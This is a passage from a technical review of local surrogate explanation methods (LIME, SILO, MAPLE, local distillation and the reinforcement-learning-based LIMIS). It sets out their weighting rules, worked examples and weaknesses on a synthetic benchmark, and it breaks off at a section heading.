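A single λ for the whole dataset also assumes that one setting suits every query point and every reader. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) recommends fitting surrogates over a range of neighbourhood sizes rather than looking for one right level of locality. It counts wide coverage as an advantage because it shows the user more about where the surrogate generalises. In Syn1, the formula from h = 1 is identical to the one from the entire correct side, but a reader who knows that it holds for half of all inputs has learned much more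 about the black box.

### Two names for the same failure

The 2019 and 2022 versions of the paper describe the λ experiment in the same way but name the failures differently:

| | Too few examples (λ too high) | Too many examples (λ too low) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | overfitting | underfitting |
| 2022 version | underfitting | learning feature relationships that may generalise poorly |

The 2022 version is also internally inconsistent. When it introduces the method, it repeats the 2019 position that a low-capacity model should learn from a minimal number of examples to avoid underfitting.

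A small model fitted to too many examples can both underfit and learn relationships that generalise poorly. The global fit to Syn1 underfits because a linear formula cannot switch at X₁₀ = 0. Its weights on X₃ and X₄ also generalise poorly, because they come from examples on the other side of that boundary and are useless at a query point where X₁₀ is negative.

The disagreement over too few examples is harder to settle, and it depends on how ridge regression, which both versions use for their linear surrogates, treats features that the examples do not cover. If the features are uncorrelated across the examples, ridge multiplies each least-squares weight by

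s²/(s² + c),

where s² is the sum of the feature's squared values over the examples and c is the strength of the ridge penalty. A feature that varies a lot keeps nearly all of its weight. If a feature is zero in every example, the examples contain no information about it, and the penalty sets its weight to zero.

Suppose the true formula is X₁ + 2X₂ and the only example is X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, with the label 1. With a very small penalty, ridge returns a formula close to X₁. It matches its example almost perfectly but predicts 0 instead of 2 at X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1. This is overfitting by the usual test, but it also sounds like underfitting, because the formula is too simple: it leaves out the effect of X₂.

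Increasing the penalty makes the second label more accurate. Yoon and colleagues used c = 1, which gives 0.5X₁ in this example, so the surrogate is wrong even on the example it was fitted to. Low example weights have a similar effect, because each squared value in s² is multiplied by its example's weight. With twenty examples that have values around 1 and full weight, ridge keeps 20/21, or about 95%, of a coefficient. If each example has a weight of 0.05, s² is only 1 and ridge halves the coefficient, unless the software rescales the weights first. A high λ lowers the weights, so it can shrink the whole formula towards a constant.

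Bias and variance describe this better than either label. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) analyses linear regression with exact labels, where the remaining error comes from the part of the true weights that lies in directions the examples do not cover. In Syn1, with the intercept fixed at zero, k random examples from the correct side and a negligible ridge penalty, the expected squared distance from the truth is 5(1 − k/11) for k up to 11. With three examples this is about 3.6 (2.6 from squared bias due to missing directions and 1.0 from variance), which is worse than the global fit's 2.5. The small model needs six examples from the correct side to beat the global fit on average, and eleven to eliminate the error.

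The 2019 label is therefore correct only while the surrogate still matches its few examples, and the 2022 label applies when the ridge penalty has shrunk the surrogate so much that it fails on those examples too. The experiment doesn't establish which label applies, because the researchers plotted fidelity at the query points and the average selection probability, and neither measures how well the surrogates matched their own examples.

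### How few is "few"?

When examples have unequal weights, simply counting them says little. At the query stage, *LIMIS* gives every training example a weight instead of picking a definite subset, so in a literal sense each of its surrogates uses the full dataset. The effective sample size converts unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted examples:

n_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²,

after scaling the weights wᵢ so that they add up to 1. Five examples with weights of 0.2 have an effective sample size of 1/(5 × 0.04) = 5. If one of them has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, it is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. If one example out of a thousand holds 90% of the weight and the rest share the remainder, it is about 1.2, which is roughly the situation LIME was in when its coefficients vanished.

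The formula also shows that a surrogate with skewed weights can still depend on many examples. *LIMIS* reports that on the synthetic functions some examples had average weights above 0.5, while many others were below 0.1. If 100 examples have a weight of 0.6 and 1,900 have a weight of 0.05, the 1,900 hold 61% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 590. If the low weights were 0.005 instead, it would be about 134. How close to zero the selector pushes the low weights therefore largely determines whether a surrogate depends on a small number of examples.

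A linear surrogate without a penalty needs at least as many independent examples as it has unknowns. This minimum is 12 for Syn1, but the income data has 108 columns once each category has its own column, and the blog data has 280 features. Fifty examples would be ample for Syn1 but would leave most directions in the blog data uncovered. On the fuel-economy data, Craig and colleagues fit a formula with eight features using effective sample sizes of 39 to 172 out of 235 cars, well above the minimum. When the effective sample size is small, their method gives more weight to the teacher's prediction at the query point.

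A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the formula uses only the weights, not the inputs. Twelve copies of the same example have an effective sample size of 12 but supply only one equation. A thousand equally weighted examples from the wrong side of Syn1 have an effective sample size of 1,000, but the surrogate fitted to them is √10 away from the truth.

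## How can examples be chosen by a fixed rule?

A fixed rule is a formula, chosen in advance, that gives each example a weight for a particular query point. The formula does not change with how well the resulting surrogates match the black box. The best-known rules differ in what they compare. LIME compares inputs, SILO and MAPLE compare the leaves that inputs reach in a random forest, and local distillation compares the teacher's predictions.

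### LIME: invented examples weighted by distance

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains single predictions of any classifier. LIME splits the query point into components that a reader can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes variants by deleting random words or greying out random patches. The number removed is also random, so some variants are close to the original and others have lost nearly everything. The black box scores each variant z, and LIME weights it by its distance D from the original, using π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. D is the cosine distance for texts and the straight-line distance for images. In a text of ten different words, deleting five gives a cosine distance of 0.29 and deleting nine gives 0.68. With σ = 0.5, the two variants get weights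 of 0.71 and 0.15.

LIME then looks for the linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

while using at most K components. Here z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which components the variant kept. Checking every possible set of K components would take too long, so LIME picks the set with a lasso and then refits those weights by least squares without the penalty. With 5,000 variants, this took less than three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, Google's image classifier.

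In one test, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post revealed a problem that the accuracy score had not. It put large weights on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the components limit what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of image patches will show why. A linear formula can also fail if the black box is highly nonlinear near the query point. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the variants and showing it to the user. This would reveal a poor fit, but not a badly chosen neighbourhood if the measurement used the same weights as the fitting.

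### Bins instead of slopes

The LIME software treats tables of numbers differently. By default it cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. To invent an example, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin. The surrogate receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, depending on whether the example is in the same bin as the query point. An example that differs in m bins has a weight of

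exp(−m/(2ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width in this version.

The query point's exact position inside its bins therefore has no effect on the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that two people in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even when the black box gives them different scores. Two very similar people on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations.

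The coefficients are not slopes either. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived them for a linear black box and a large number of examples. Their result can be rearranged as

coefficient of feature j = a_j × (average of x_j inside the query point's bin − average of x_j outside it),

where a_j is the black box's true slope and both averages use LIME's weights. A feature that the black box ignores gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. However, the bracket depends only on LIME's settings and the query point, and it can be zero for a feature that matters.

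They showed this with the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ in a table of ten features. The two slopes are equal in size, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at ν = 1, and the second disappeared at ν = 0.53. This analysis weights examples by their actual distance from the query point, so a smaller ν pulls the weighted average of x₂ closer to that point. At ν = 0.53 this average lies exactly in the middle of the query point's bin, so the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the bracket is zero.

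The default weights depend only on how many features fall in a different bin from the query point. With these weights, the coefficients for a linear black box depend on the number of bins but not on the kernel width. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the query point is at 0.5. Four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the query point is in the third. The bracket is the average of that bin minus the mean of the other three averages, 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3, or about 3.3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, the query point is in the middle bin, and the bracket is zero. In an experiment of this kind, switching from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients to nearly zero.

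### Kernel width and feature scaling

If the black box is not linear, the width ν matters under the default weights too. As ν shrinks, all the coefficients approach zero, and as it grows, the examples approach equal weight. In between, a coefficient can change sign, as happened for one feature of a model trained on wine data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that slightly changing the width could change LIME's coefficients a lot on a German credit dataset with 1,000 rows and 20 features. Nobody knows the correct local coefficients on real data, so the width can't be tuned to match them.

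The default width is very large. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives it as ν = √(0.75d) for d features. The smallest weight, given to an example that differs from the query point in every bin, is then exp(−d/(1.5d)), or 0.51 for any number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives the default as ¾√d, which would make the smallest weight 0.41, and concludes that such a width is not truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg call the default satisfactory and advise against small widths, where coefficients vanish and change sign. The default gives stable coefficients, but they describe the black box over most of the input space, so both judgements are reasonable.

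*OptiLIME* (2020) measured this trade-off on a toy dataset, where a wider kernel made repeated runs agree more closely but worsened the linear fit. Generating more examples can stabilise a narrow kernel, but it can take a lot of computation. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients come within a chosen margin of their long-run values if the number of examples reaches a bound containing the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that factor by about 163,000. The proof doesn't show that this many examples are necessary, so fewer may be enough in practice.

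Versions of LIME that use straight-line distance also depend on the units of each feature. If one person is 20 years older than the query point and another has $100 more in capital gains, their squared distances are 400 and 10,000. If we record capital gains in thousands of dollars, the second distance falls to 0.01 and the second person becomes the closer one. *LIMIS* lists sensitivity to normalisation as one of LIME's basic difficulties. Standardising the features or sorting them into quartile bins removes the dependence on units, but both methods give an irrelevant feature as much influence on the distance as an important one.

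### What recent variants changed

Many variants adapt LIME to other kinds of data. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graph neural networks, survival models and health data recorded over time. Other variants change how LIME generates its examples. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, nearly identical inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. This concentrates the examples at the decision boundary, where LIME's random perturbations may produce few.

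According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, most attention has gone to LIME's type of surrogate rather than its choice of examples. The paper replaces the linear formula with a decision tree trained like a neural network, but still lists the kernel width, distance measure and perturbation strategy as hard to tune. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses a nonlinear surrogate called HF-LIME. Over six kernel widths from 0.1 to the default, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's, while that of LEMON, a rival method, was 47% lower. A surrogate with more capacity can match the same examples more closely, so the HF-LIME result is not evidence of a better way to choose them.

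Changing the kernel changes what the coefficients mean. With a particular kernel and no penalty, LIME becomes KernelSHAP, whose coefficients are Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a total among contributors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that locality is a modelling assumption and not purely a matter of geometry. Its example is MAPLE, which takes its neighbourhoods from a predictive model.

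### SILO: examples that share leaves

Adam Bloniarz and colleagues introduced SILO in 2016 as a way to improve the predictions of random forests. A random forest is a set of decision trees grown with some randomness, and its prediction is the average of theirs. SILO treats two inputs as similar if many of the trees send them to the same leaf. As *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* restates it, the weight of training example x_i at query point x is

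w(x_i, x) = (1/K) Σ_k c_k(x_i, x)/n_k(x).

K is the number of trees. c_k is 1 if tree k puts the query point and the training example in the same leaf and 0 otherwise, and n_k is the number of training examples in the query point's leaf in tree k. With two trees, the query point's leaf might hold 4 examples in one and 10 in the other. An example in both leaves then has a weight of ½(1/4 + 1/10) = 0.175, while one only in the larger leaf has a weight of 0.05. The weights of all the training examples always add up to 1.

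An ordinary forest predicts the weighted average of the labels. SILO instead uses the same weights to fit a linear formula:

b = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy,

where X holds the training inputs, W has the weights on its diagonal and y holds the labels. Bloniarz and colleagues found that this reduces the forest's bias and increases its variance. To explain a black box, one trains the forest on the black box's outputs and uses those outputs as y. Unlike LIME, SILO needs no invented inputs and no distance measure, but it can use only the examples that the training set happens to contain.

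The neighbourhoods adapt to the function. In an experiment with five features, only one of which affected the output, the most influential examples were closer to the query point in that feature when the function was steep than when it was flat. In the other four features, they were spread like the whole dataset. When the function had a jump, the trees split near it, so the neighbourhood stopped there even if the query point was right beside the jump. If a user plots the influential examples feature by feature, a lopsided plot suggests a nearby jump.

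### MAPLE: SILO with fewer features

MAPLE, the method that *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* introduces, keeps SILO's weights and removes features from the formula. It scores feature j by

s_j = Σ_k 1[tree k splits on j first] × r_k,

where r_k is how much the first split of tree k reduces the variation in the labels. MAPLE keeps the d features with the highest scores, tries every possible d, and chooses the one that predicts best on validation data. The formula at every query point uses the same d features, so this reduces the number of weights to fit without making the choice of features local.

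The researchers first tested MAPLE as a predictor on eight datasets, after standardising every variable to a variance of 1. On a crime dataset with 103 features, the random forest had a root mean squared error of 1.01, about the same as always predicting the mean. SILO's error was 0.53 and MAPLE's was 0.33. But a single linear regression fitted to the whole dataset also had an error of 0.33, so this case shows the value of a linear formula rather than of local examples. On two other datasets, linear regression had almost no error.

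They then compared MAPLE with LIME as explanations of a support vector regression, an opaque model. The table shows each method's error on inputs made by adding noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to the query point. It also shows which method was significantly better at σ = 0.25.

| Dataset | Features | LIME, σ = 0.1 | MAPLE, σ = 0.1 | Better at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 | MAPLE |
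| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 | MAPLE |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 | MAPLE |
| Red wine | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 | MAPLE |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 | neither |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 | LIME |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 | LIME |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 | LIME |

At σ = 0.1, MAPLE had the lower error on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference was not statistically significant. At σ = 0.25, LIME had the lower error on the three datasets with the most features. The researchers consider that neighbourhood unreasonably large in high dimensions. Noise of 0.25 in each of 103 features moves an input about 2.5 units in total, compared with 0.7 units for eight features. Even so, the ranking on these datasets depends on σ, a test setting with no correct value.

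The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the forest weights, because MAPLE and LIME differ in both their examples and how they select features. A reviewer of *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* asked for a comparison between MAPLE and SILO, which would at least have shown what the feature selection adds. The researchers replied that SILO's formulas would use many more features. The reviewer was still concerned that the datasets were small, with at most 2,214 examples. *LIMIS* objects that SILO and MAPLE build their forests independently of the surrogates. A forest that predicts the output well won't necessarily pick the examples that suit a linear formula.

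### Local distillation: examples with similar predictions

Craig and colleagues compare examples only by the teacher's predictions for them. They argue that distances between inputs become less useful as the number of features grows, whereas each prediction is a single number however many features there are. In medicine, for example, a patient's formula would be fitted mostly to patients with a similar predicted risk.

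The first step is to check whether the teacher is worth using. The method fits one global linear model and computes

μ = (squared error of the global linear model)/(squared error of the teacher),

with both errors from cross-validation. If μ is 1 or less, it returns the global model for every query point and stops. Craig and colleagues concede that a teacher with no overall advantage might still help in some regions, but they found local estimates of the ratio too variable to rely on. On the Auto MPG data the errors were 12.81 and 6.31, so μ was 2.03 and the method continued.

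The second step weights the training examples. If f is the teacher and x* the query point, example j gets a weight of

S_j = exp(−d_j)/Σ_k exp(−d_k), with d_j = (f(x_j) − f(x*))²/v,

where v is the variance of the teacher's predictions on the training set. Each f(x_j) comes from a version of the teacher that has not seen that example's label. Otherwise the teacher might partly repeat the labels it had memorised, and the weights would follow their noise.

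The formula fixes the neighbourhood's width, so there is no width to tune, although someone still had to choose it, as with LIME. Before rescaling, a car whose predicted fuel economy is one standard deviation from the query car's has a weight of 0.37, and a car two standard deviations away has a weight of 0.02. This neighbourhood is fairly wide. On Auto MPG, the median effective sample size was 141 out of 235 training cars.

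In the third step, the method finds the weights b that minimise

½ Σ S_j (y_j − x_j·b)² + μ/(2√n_eff) × (f(x*) − x*·b)² + penalty,

where n_eff is the effective sample size and the penalty is the usual mix of absolute and squared terms, with its strength taken from the global model. The middle term treats the teacher's prediction at the query point as one extra data point, which pulls the formula toward that prediction. Its influence grows when the teacher is much better than the global model or when similar examples are scarce. For the median car its weight is 2.03/√141 = 0.17, while all the training cars together have a weight of 1. The extra point therefore counts as much as about 24 typical neighbours.

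The y_j in the first term are true outcomes, not the teacher's outputs, because the formula is meant to replace the teacher. Replacing y_j with f(x_j) would make the method produce an ordinary surrogate, like LIME's.

### How accurate the local formulas are

On the held-out cars, the local formulas kept 94% of TabPFN's improvement in squared error over the global lasso.

The result was similar on a wider benchmark of 17 datasets with 159 to 4,177 rows, each split at random 20 times. With TabPFN as the teacher, the local lassos beat the global lasso on all 17 datasets and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's gain (range 72% to 104%). Their median R² was 0.006 below TabPFN's. This is strong evidence that linear formulas fitted point by point can predict nearly as well as a much larger model on tables of this size. These figures measure accuracy, not how closely the formulas follow the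 teacher.

The extra data point makes the accuracy harder to interpret. If its weight were infinite, every formula would reproduce the teacher's prediction at its own query point. The student would then be exactly as accurate as the teacher, regardless of its training examples or coefficients. Craig and colleagues compared the full method with versions that had only the similarity weights, only the extra point, or neither. The full method was best or tied for best on nearly every dataset, so the choice of examples does contribute to accuracy. But they measured the accuracy of predictions, and a formula can predict well at one point with the wrong coefficients.

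### The rules on Syn1

Syn1, where the sign of X₁₀ alone decides which formula applies, shows how each rule can go wrong. The example below is a calculation from the definitions, not an experiment. The query point again has X₁₀ = −1 and every other feature equal to 0, so the correct weights on the first four features are (1, 2, 0, 0).

LIME's distance treats all eleven features alike, so X₁₀ has little influence on the weights. At the default kernel width, being in a different bin for one feature multiplies an example's weight by exp(−1/16.5), or 0.94. The query point is in the lowest of X₁₀'s four bins, and the two upper bins are on the wrong side of the switch. Those two bins get 2 × 0.94/(1 + 3 × 0.94), or 49%, of the total weight, compared with 50% under random selection. This may be why LIME's formulas for Syn1 were no closer to the truth than the global fit. Reducing the wrong side's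 share to 10% would require a width of about 0.42. But a kernel that narrow also reduces the weight of examples that differ in the ten other features, so the effective sample size of 5,000 invented examples would be about ten or less, too few to estimate twelve unknowns.

A forest can do better, but it splits only on features that help to predict the output, and a first split on X₁₀ doesn't help because the average output is 0 on both sides of the switch. X₁₀ becomes useful after a split on X₂, because among examples with positive X₂ the average output is 1.6 where X₁₀ is negative and 0 where it is positive. A split on X₄ would then reduce the error just as much, so some trees will separate the two sides late or not at all. If a tenth of SILO's weight remained on the wrong side, then by the 3.16p rule, the error would be roughly 0.3, far below the global fit's 1.58. The forest also wastes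 examples by splitting on X₁ to X₄, which affect the output but not which formula applies.

MAPLE's scores depend only on first splits, so X₁₀ would score close to zero and probably drop out of the formula. Dropping it does no harm, because neither of the correct formulas contains X₁₀. Keeping only X₁ to X₄ would also reduce the unknowns from twelve to five. But a reader would have to plot the influential examples to see that X₁₀ matters.

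Local distillation has the most trouble here. On both sides of the switch, the output is one standard normal feature plus twice another, so it has the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 5. Any given prediction is therefore equally likely on either side, and even with a perfect teacher, half of the total weight falls on the wrong side at every query point.

Selecting examples by their output also shrinks the formula's coefficients. At this query point the teacher predicts 0, and the example weights exp(−Y²/5) cut the variance of the output from 5 to 5/3. The average product of X₁ and Y falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Least squares accounts for the correlations that the weights create between some features, and gives coefficients of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5). These are half the size of the global fit's coefficients and lie 1.77 from the true values, slightly further than the global fit's 1.58.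 The extra data point cannot correct them because the formula already predicts 0 at the query point.

Syn1 is an unfavourable case for this method, since the coefficients don't vary with the level of the output at all, as they did on the fuel-economy data. Craig and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness in a simulation of their own. Their function was

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + (2 + x₁ − x₂)x₃,

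with a gradient-boosted teacher and between 100 and 800 features, nearly all of them irrelevant. Across query points, the fitted coefficients of x₁ and x₂ had correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 with the true slopes. For x₃, whose true slope is 2 + x₁ − x₂, the correlation was only 0.14 to 0.34. They explain that points with very different values of x₁ − x₂ can have similar predictions, so each local formula returns roughly the average slope of a mixed group.

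## How does reinforcement learning choose the examples?

Yoon and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a neural network and trained it on the surrogates' errors. They called the method RL-LIM (reinforcement learning-based locally interpretable modelling) in 2019 and *LIMIS* in 2022, after small changes. Trying every subset of examples is impossible, because 2,000 examples have 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets and each query point may need a different subset. Once trained, the network can instead score the examples for query points it was not trained on.

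### Three models and a two-level objective

The black box f stays fixed. The surrogate g is a ridge regression or a depth-3 tree, fitted separately at each query point. The new part is the selector h, a network that takes a query point and a training example and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how useful the example is at that point.

The selector takes as input the query point's features, the example's features and the black box's output on the example. For the income data, which has 108 columns, the input is 217 numbers. The researchers found that a network with five layers of 100 units worked reasonably well on all their datasets.

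During training, the query points come from the probe set, where the black box's outputs are available for scoring. If q is a probe point and g_q is the surrogate fitted for it, the selector's task is to minimise

average over q of |f(q) − g_q(q)| + λ × average of h(q, x, f(x)),

where g_q is the surrogate that minimises

average over x of h(q, x, f(x)) × (f(x) − g(x))².

This is a two-level problem, with one minimisation inside another. The inner minimisation fits the surrogate to the training examples, weighted by the selector. The outer minimisation adjusts the selector so that the fitted surrogate matches the black box at q, a point not among those examples. The average weight in the λ term equals the expected share of examples selected.

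The objective has no distance term. In Syn1, an example with X₁₀ = −3 can get a high weight at a query point with X₁₀ = −0.1 because the same formula applies to both.

Like LMAE, the objective scores each surrogate only at q, so a surrogate can score well with meaningless coefficients. The selector receives q and every example's output, so a large enough selector could learn to predict f(q) by itself and keep only the examples with outputs close to that prediction. The surrogate would then be almost flat but still match the black box at q. This can't have happened much on Syn1, where the coefficients were 0.16 from the true ones on average, compared with 2.24 for a constant surrogate. The objective itself doesn't prevent it on real data.

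### One round of training

The researchers first run the black box on the training and probe sets and record its outputs. They then repeat four steps for a batch of probe points:

1. The selector computes a probability wᵢ = h(q, xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) for each training example.
2. A random draw keeps each example with probability wᵢ, independently of the others. Let cᵢ be 1 if the draw keeps example i and 0 if not.
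3. A surrogate is fitted to the kept examples, all with equal weight.
4. The surrogate's error at q, plus λ times the share of examples kept, becomes the signal that updates the selector. Subsets with a low total become more likely in later draws.

Sampling the examples makes the selector try different combinations. If it always used the examples it currently rates highest, it would learn little about the others.

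This is reinforcement learning in a narrow sense. *LIMIS* defines the state as the input features, the action as the choice of subset, and the reward as the surrogate's fidelity. Each probe point involves one action and one reward, and the action does not affect which probe point comes next. The method therefore does not need a discount factor or a return over an episode, both of which matter for a vehicle's policy. Williams (1992) calls this an immediate-reinforcement task in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which also introduced REINFORCE, the algorithm that performs the update in step 4.

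### Why ordinary backpropagation fails

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through each step of the calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Backpropagation can't work backwards through the random draw of examples.

To keep an example with probability 0.5, a computer generates a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps the example if u is below 0.5. If u is 0.3, the computer still keeps the example when the probability rises to 0.501, so the surrogate and its error stay the same. The derivative of the error with respect to the probability is therefore zero, except when u is exactly at the threshold, where the outcome jumps and has no derivative.

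The average loss over many draws does change smoothly. Suppose that only one example is in question, and that the surrogate's error is 0.2 with it and 0.8 without it. If the draw keeps it with probability w, the expected error is

0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.6w,

which has a slope of −0.6. Raising w is clearly right, although no single draw has a slope that would reveal it.

### Deriving the gradient

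REINFORCE estimates the slope of the average from individual draws. For one probe point, the probability of drawing a particular subset c is

ρ(c) = Π wᵢ^cᵢ (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − cᵢ),

with one factor for each training example. Let R(c) be the surrogate's error at q plus λ times the share of examples kept. The expected loss is

J = Σ ρ(c) R(c),

summed over all possible subsets. The selector's parameters affect how likely each subset is, but they don't affect R(c), because a given subset always produces the same surrogate. The gradient with respect to the parameters is therefore

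∇J = Σ R(c) ∇ρ(c).

This sum has far too many terms to compute. To estimate it by sampling, one has to rewrite it as an average over draws, which requires a factor of ρ(c) in each term. The identity ∇ρ = ρ ∇log ρ supplies it:

∇J = Σ ρ(c) R(c) ∇log ρ(c) = E[R(c) ∇log ρ(c)].

So one can draw a subset, fit the surrogate, and multiply its loss by ∇log ρ(c), which gives the correct gradient on average. The formula uses the value of the reward R but not its derivative, so the surrogate can be a decision tree and the reward can include other properties. *LIMIS* suggests, for example, robustness to small changes in the input.

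The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log ρ(c) = Σ [cᵢ log wᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − wᵢ)].

If the selector computes each probability from a logit zᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)), the derivative of log ρ(c) with respect to zᵢ is simply

cᵢ − wᵢ,

a result that Williams derives for random on-off units of this kind. Backpropagation can carry this derivative from the logits back to the selector's parameters, because there is no random draw between them.

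The formula holds in the case with one example. The draw keeps the example with probability w, giving an estimate of 0.2(1 − w), and drops it with probability 1 − w, giving 0.8(0 − w). Weighted by these probabilities, the estimates average −0.6w(1 − w). This is the slope of −0.6 found above multiplied by w(1 − w), the rate at which w changes with its logit.

### A worked update

Suppose there are three training examples, each with a logit of 0 and so a probability of 0.5. The draw keeps the first two. The surrogate fitted to them has an error of 0.2 at the probe point, and λ is 0.3. The 2019 version compares this error with a baseline, the error of a single global surrogate at the same point, which we take to be 0.6. The signal is

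0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2.

The signal measures loss, so a negative value is good. With a step size of 1, each logit changes by −(−0.2) × (cᵢ − 0.5):

| Example | Kept? | cᵢ − wᵢ | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.525 |
| 3 | no | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

If the draw had kept all three examples and the error had still been 0.2, the signal would have been 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1. The logits of the kept examples would have risen by only 0.05, because keeping the third example increases the λ penalty.

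In the real method, one network produces all the logits, so they cannot be adjusted independently. An update changes the network's parameters, and therefore also changes the probabilities of similar examples at similar query points.

### What the baseline does

Without the baseline, the signal in the worked update would be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The selection probability would fall to 0.45 for the two kept examples and rise to 0.55 for the dropped one, even though the subset's error was only a third of the global surrogate's. Errors and λ penalties are never negative, so without a baseline every update makes the drawn subset less likely. Good subsets still become more likely in the long run, but only because their updates are smaller than those of bad subsets.

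The earlier case with errors of 0.2 and 0.8 shows how much noise this adds. At w = 0.5, the gradient estimate for the logit is 0.1 when the draw keeps the example and −0.4 when it drops it. The average, −0.15, is correct, but half of the estimates have the wrong sign. If we subtract a baseline of 0.5 from the error, every draw gives the correct value, since the estimate is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 when the example is kept and 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 when it is dropped.

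The average is the same in both cases because the average of cᵢ − wᵢ is w(1 − w) − (1 − w)w = 0, so any constant multiple of it also averages zero. Williams proves that this works for any baseline that does not depend on the current draw, but adds that the proof offers no basis for choosing between baselines.

The 2019 version uses the global surrogate's error as its baseline, which varies with the probe point. This helps because at some probe points every surrogate has a large error, whatever examples it is trained on. Comparing the local surrogate's error with the global surrogate's at the same point avoids penalizing the chosen subset for that. Yoon and colleagues write that the baseline made training more stable, but give no figures for the improvement. The 2022 version leaves the baseline out of its list of stages and its update formula, although its learning curves on the synthetic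 data still plot the improvement over a global surrogate.

### One reward for a whole subset

In the worked update, both kept examples got the same increase of 0.1. One of them might have come from the wrong side of a boundary and made the surrogate worse, while the other more than compensated. The reward is calculated for the whole subset, so a single draw can't show which example helped. Telling them apart takes repeated draws, because the harmful example will also appear in subsets that get low rewards.

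This problem grows with the number of examples. Suppose there are 2,000, each kept with probability 0.5, and that keeping any one raises or lowers the error by the same small amount. Even if the baseline equals the average loss, the noise in the gradient estimate for one logit is √1999, or about 45, times its true value. Averaging about 2,000 draws would reduce the noise to the size of the true value. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a review of such methods, describes the general cause, which is that parts of the loss that a parameter does not influence still add to the variance of its gradient estimate.

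The shared network makes the problem much more manageable, because a single parameter could raise the logits of all the helpful examples and lower those of all the harmful ones. In the same calculation, the noise in that parameter's gradient estimate is only about 1.4 times the true value, however many examples there are. The selector is therefore much more likely to learn a general pattern, such as "X₁₀ has the same sign in the example and the query point", than the value of each example separately.

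The selector still has to find that pattern, and the early rewards give it little information. In Syn1 with 2,000 examples and selection probabilities of 0.5, about 95% of draws have between 47.8% and 52.2% of their kept examples on the wrong side. By the 3.16p rule, their coefficients are between about 1.51 and 1.65 from the truth, apart from sampling error. These surrogates are all nearly as bad as the global fit, so the selector has to learn from small differences between them.

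Large batches make those differences easier to detect. Each update averages the gradient over many probe points, each with its own draw, so random effects tend to cancel while consistent ones remain. Averaging over 100 independent draws cuts the noise to a tenth. *LIMIS* gives this noise reduction as the reason for its large batches. Each probe point requires fitting another surrogate, but a ridge formula has an exact solution that a computer finds quickly.

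### Using the trained selector

When a user asks about a new query point, the selector computes a weight for every training example, and the method fits one surrogate by minimising

Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

This stage does not draw random subsets of the training examples, because there is nothing left to explore and randomness would only make the explanation vary between runs. In *LIMIS*, drawing subsets here as well slightly increased the error on all five real datasets.

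Training therefore differs slightly from use. An example with a weight of 0.05 is included in one training draw out of twenty on average, and counts fully when it is, whereas the final fit always includes it with a weight of 0.05. The two procedures give similar surrogates when many examples have substantial weights. They can differ more when a surrogate depends on only a few examples, because some draws will miss an essential one.

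Unlike LIME and local distillation, the method does not query the black box at this stage. It needs only the black box's recorded outputs on the training set, so a user who can run the black box at the query point can use its output there as an independent check on the surrogate.

The user also gets a list of the training examples with the highest weights, but no explanation for those weights. *LIMIS* acknowledges that the selector is itself a black box, but argues that this is acceptable because the final surrogate is fully readable.

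### Alternatives to REINFORCE

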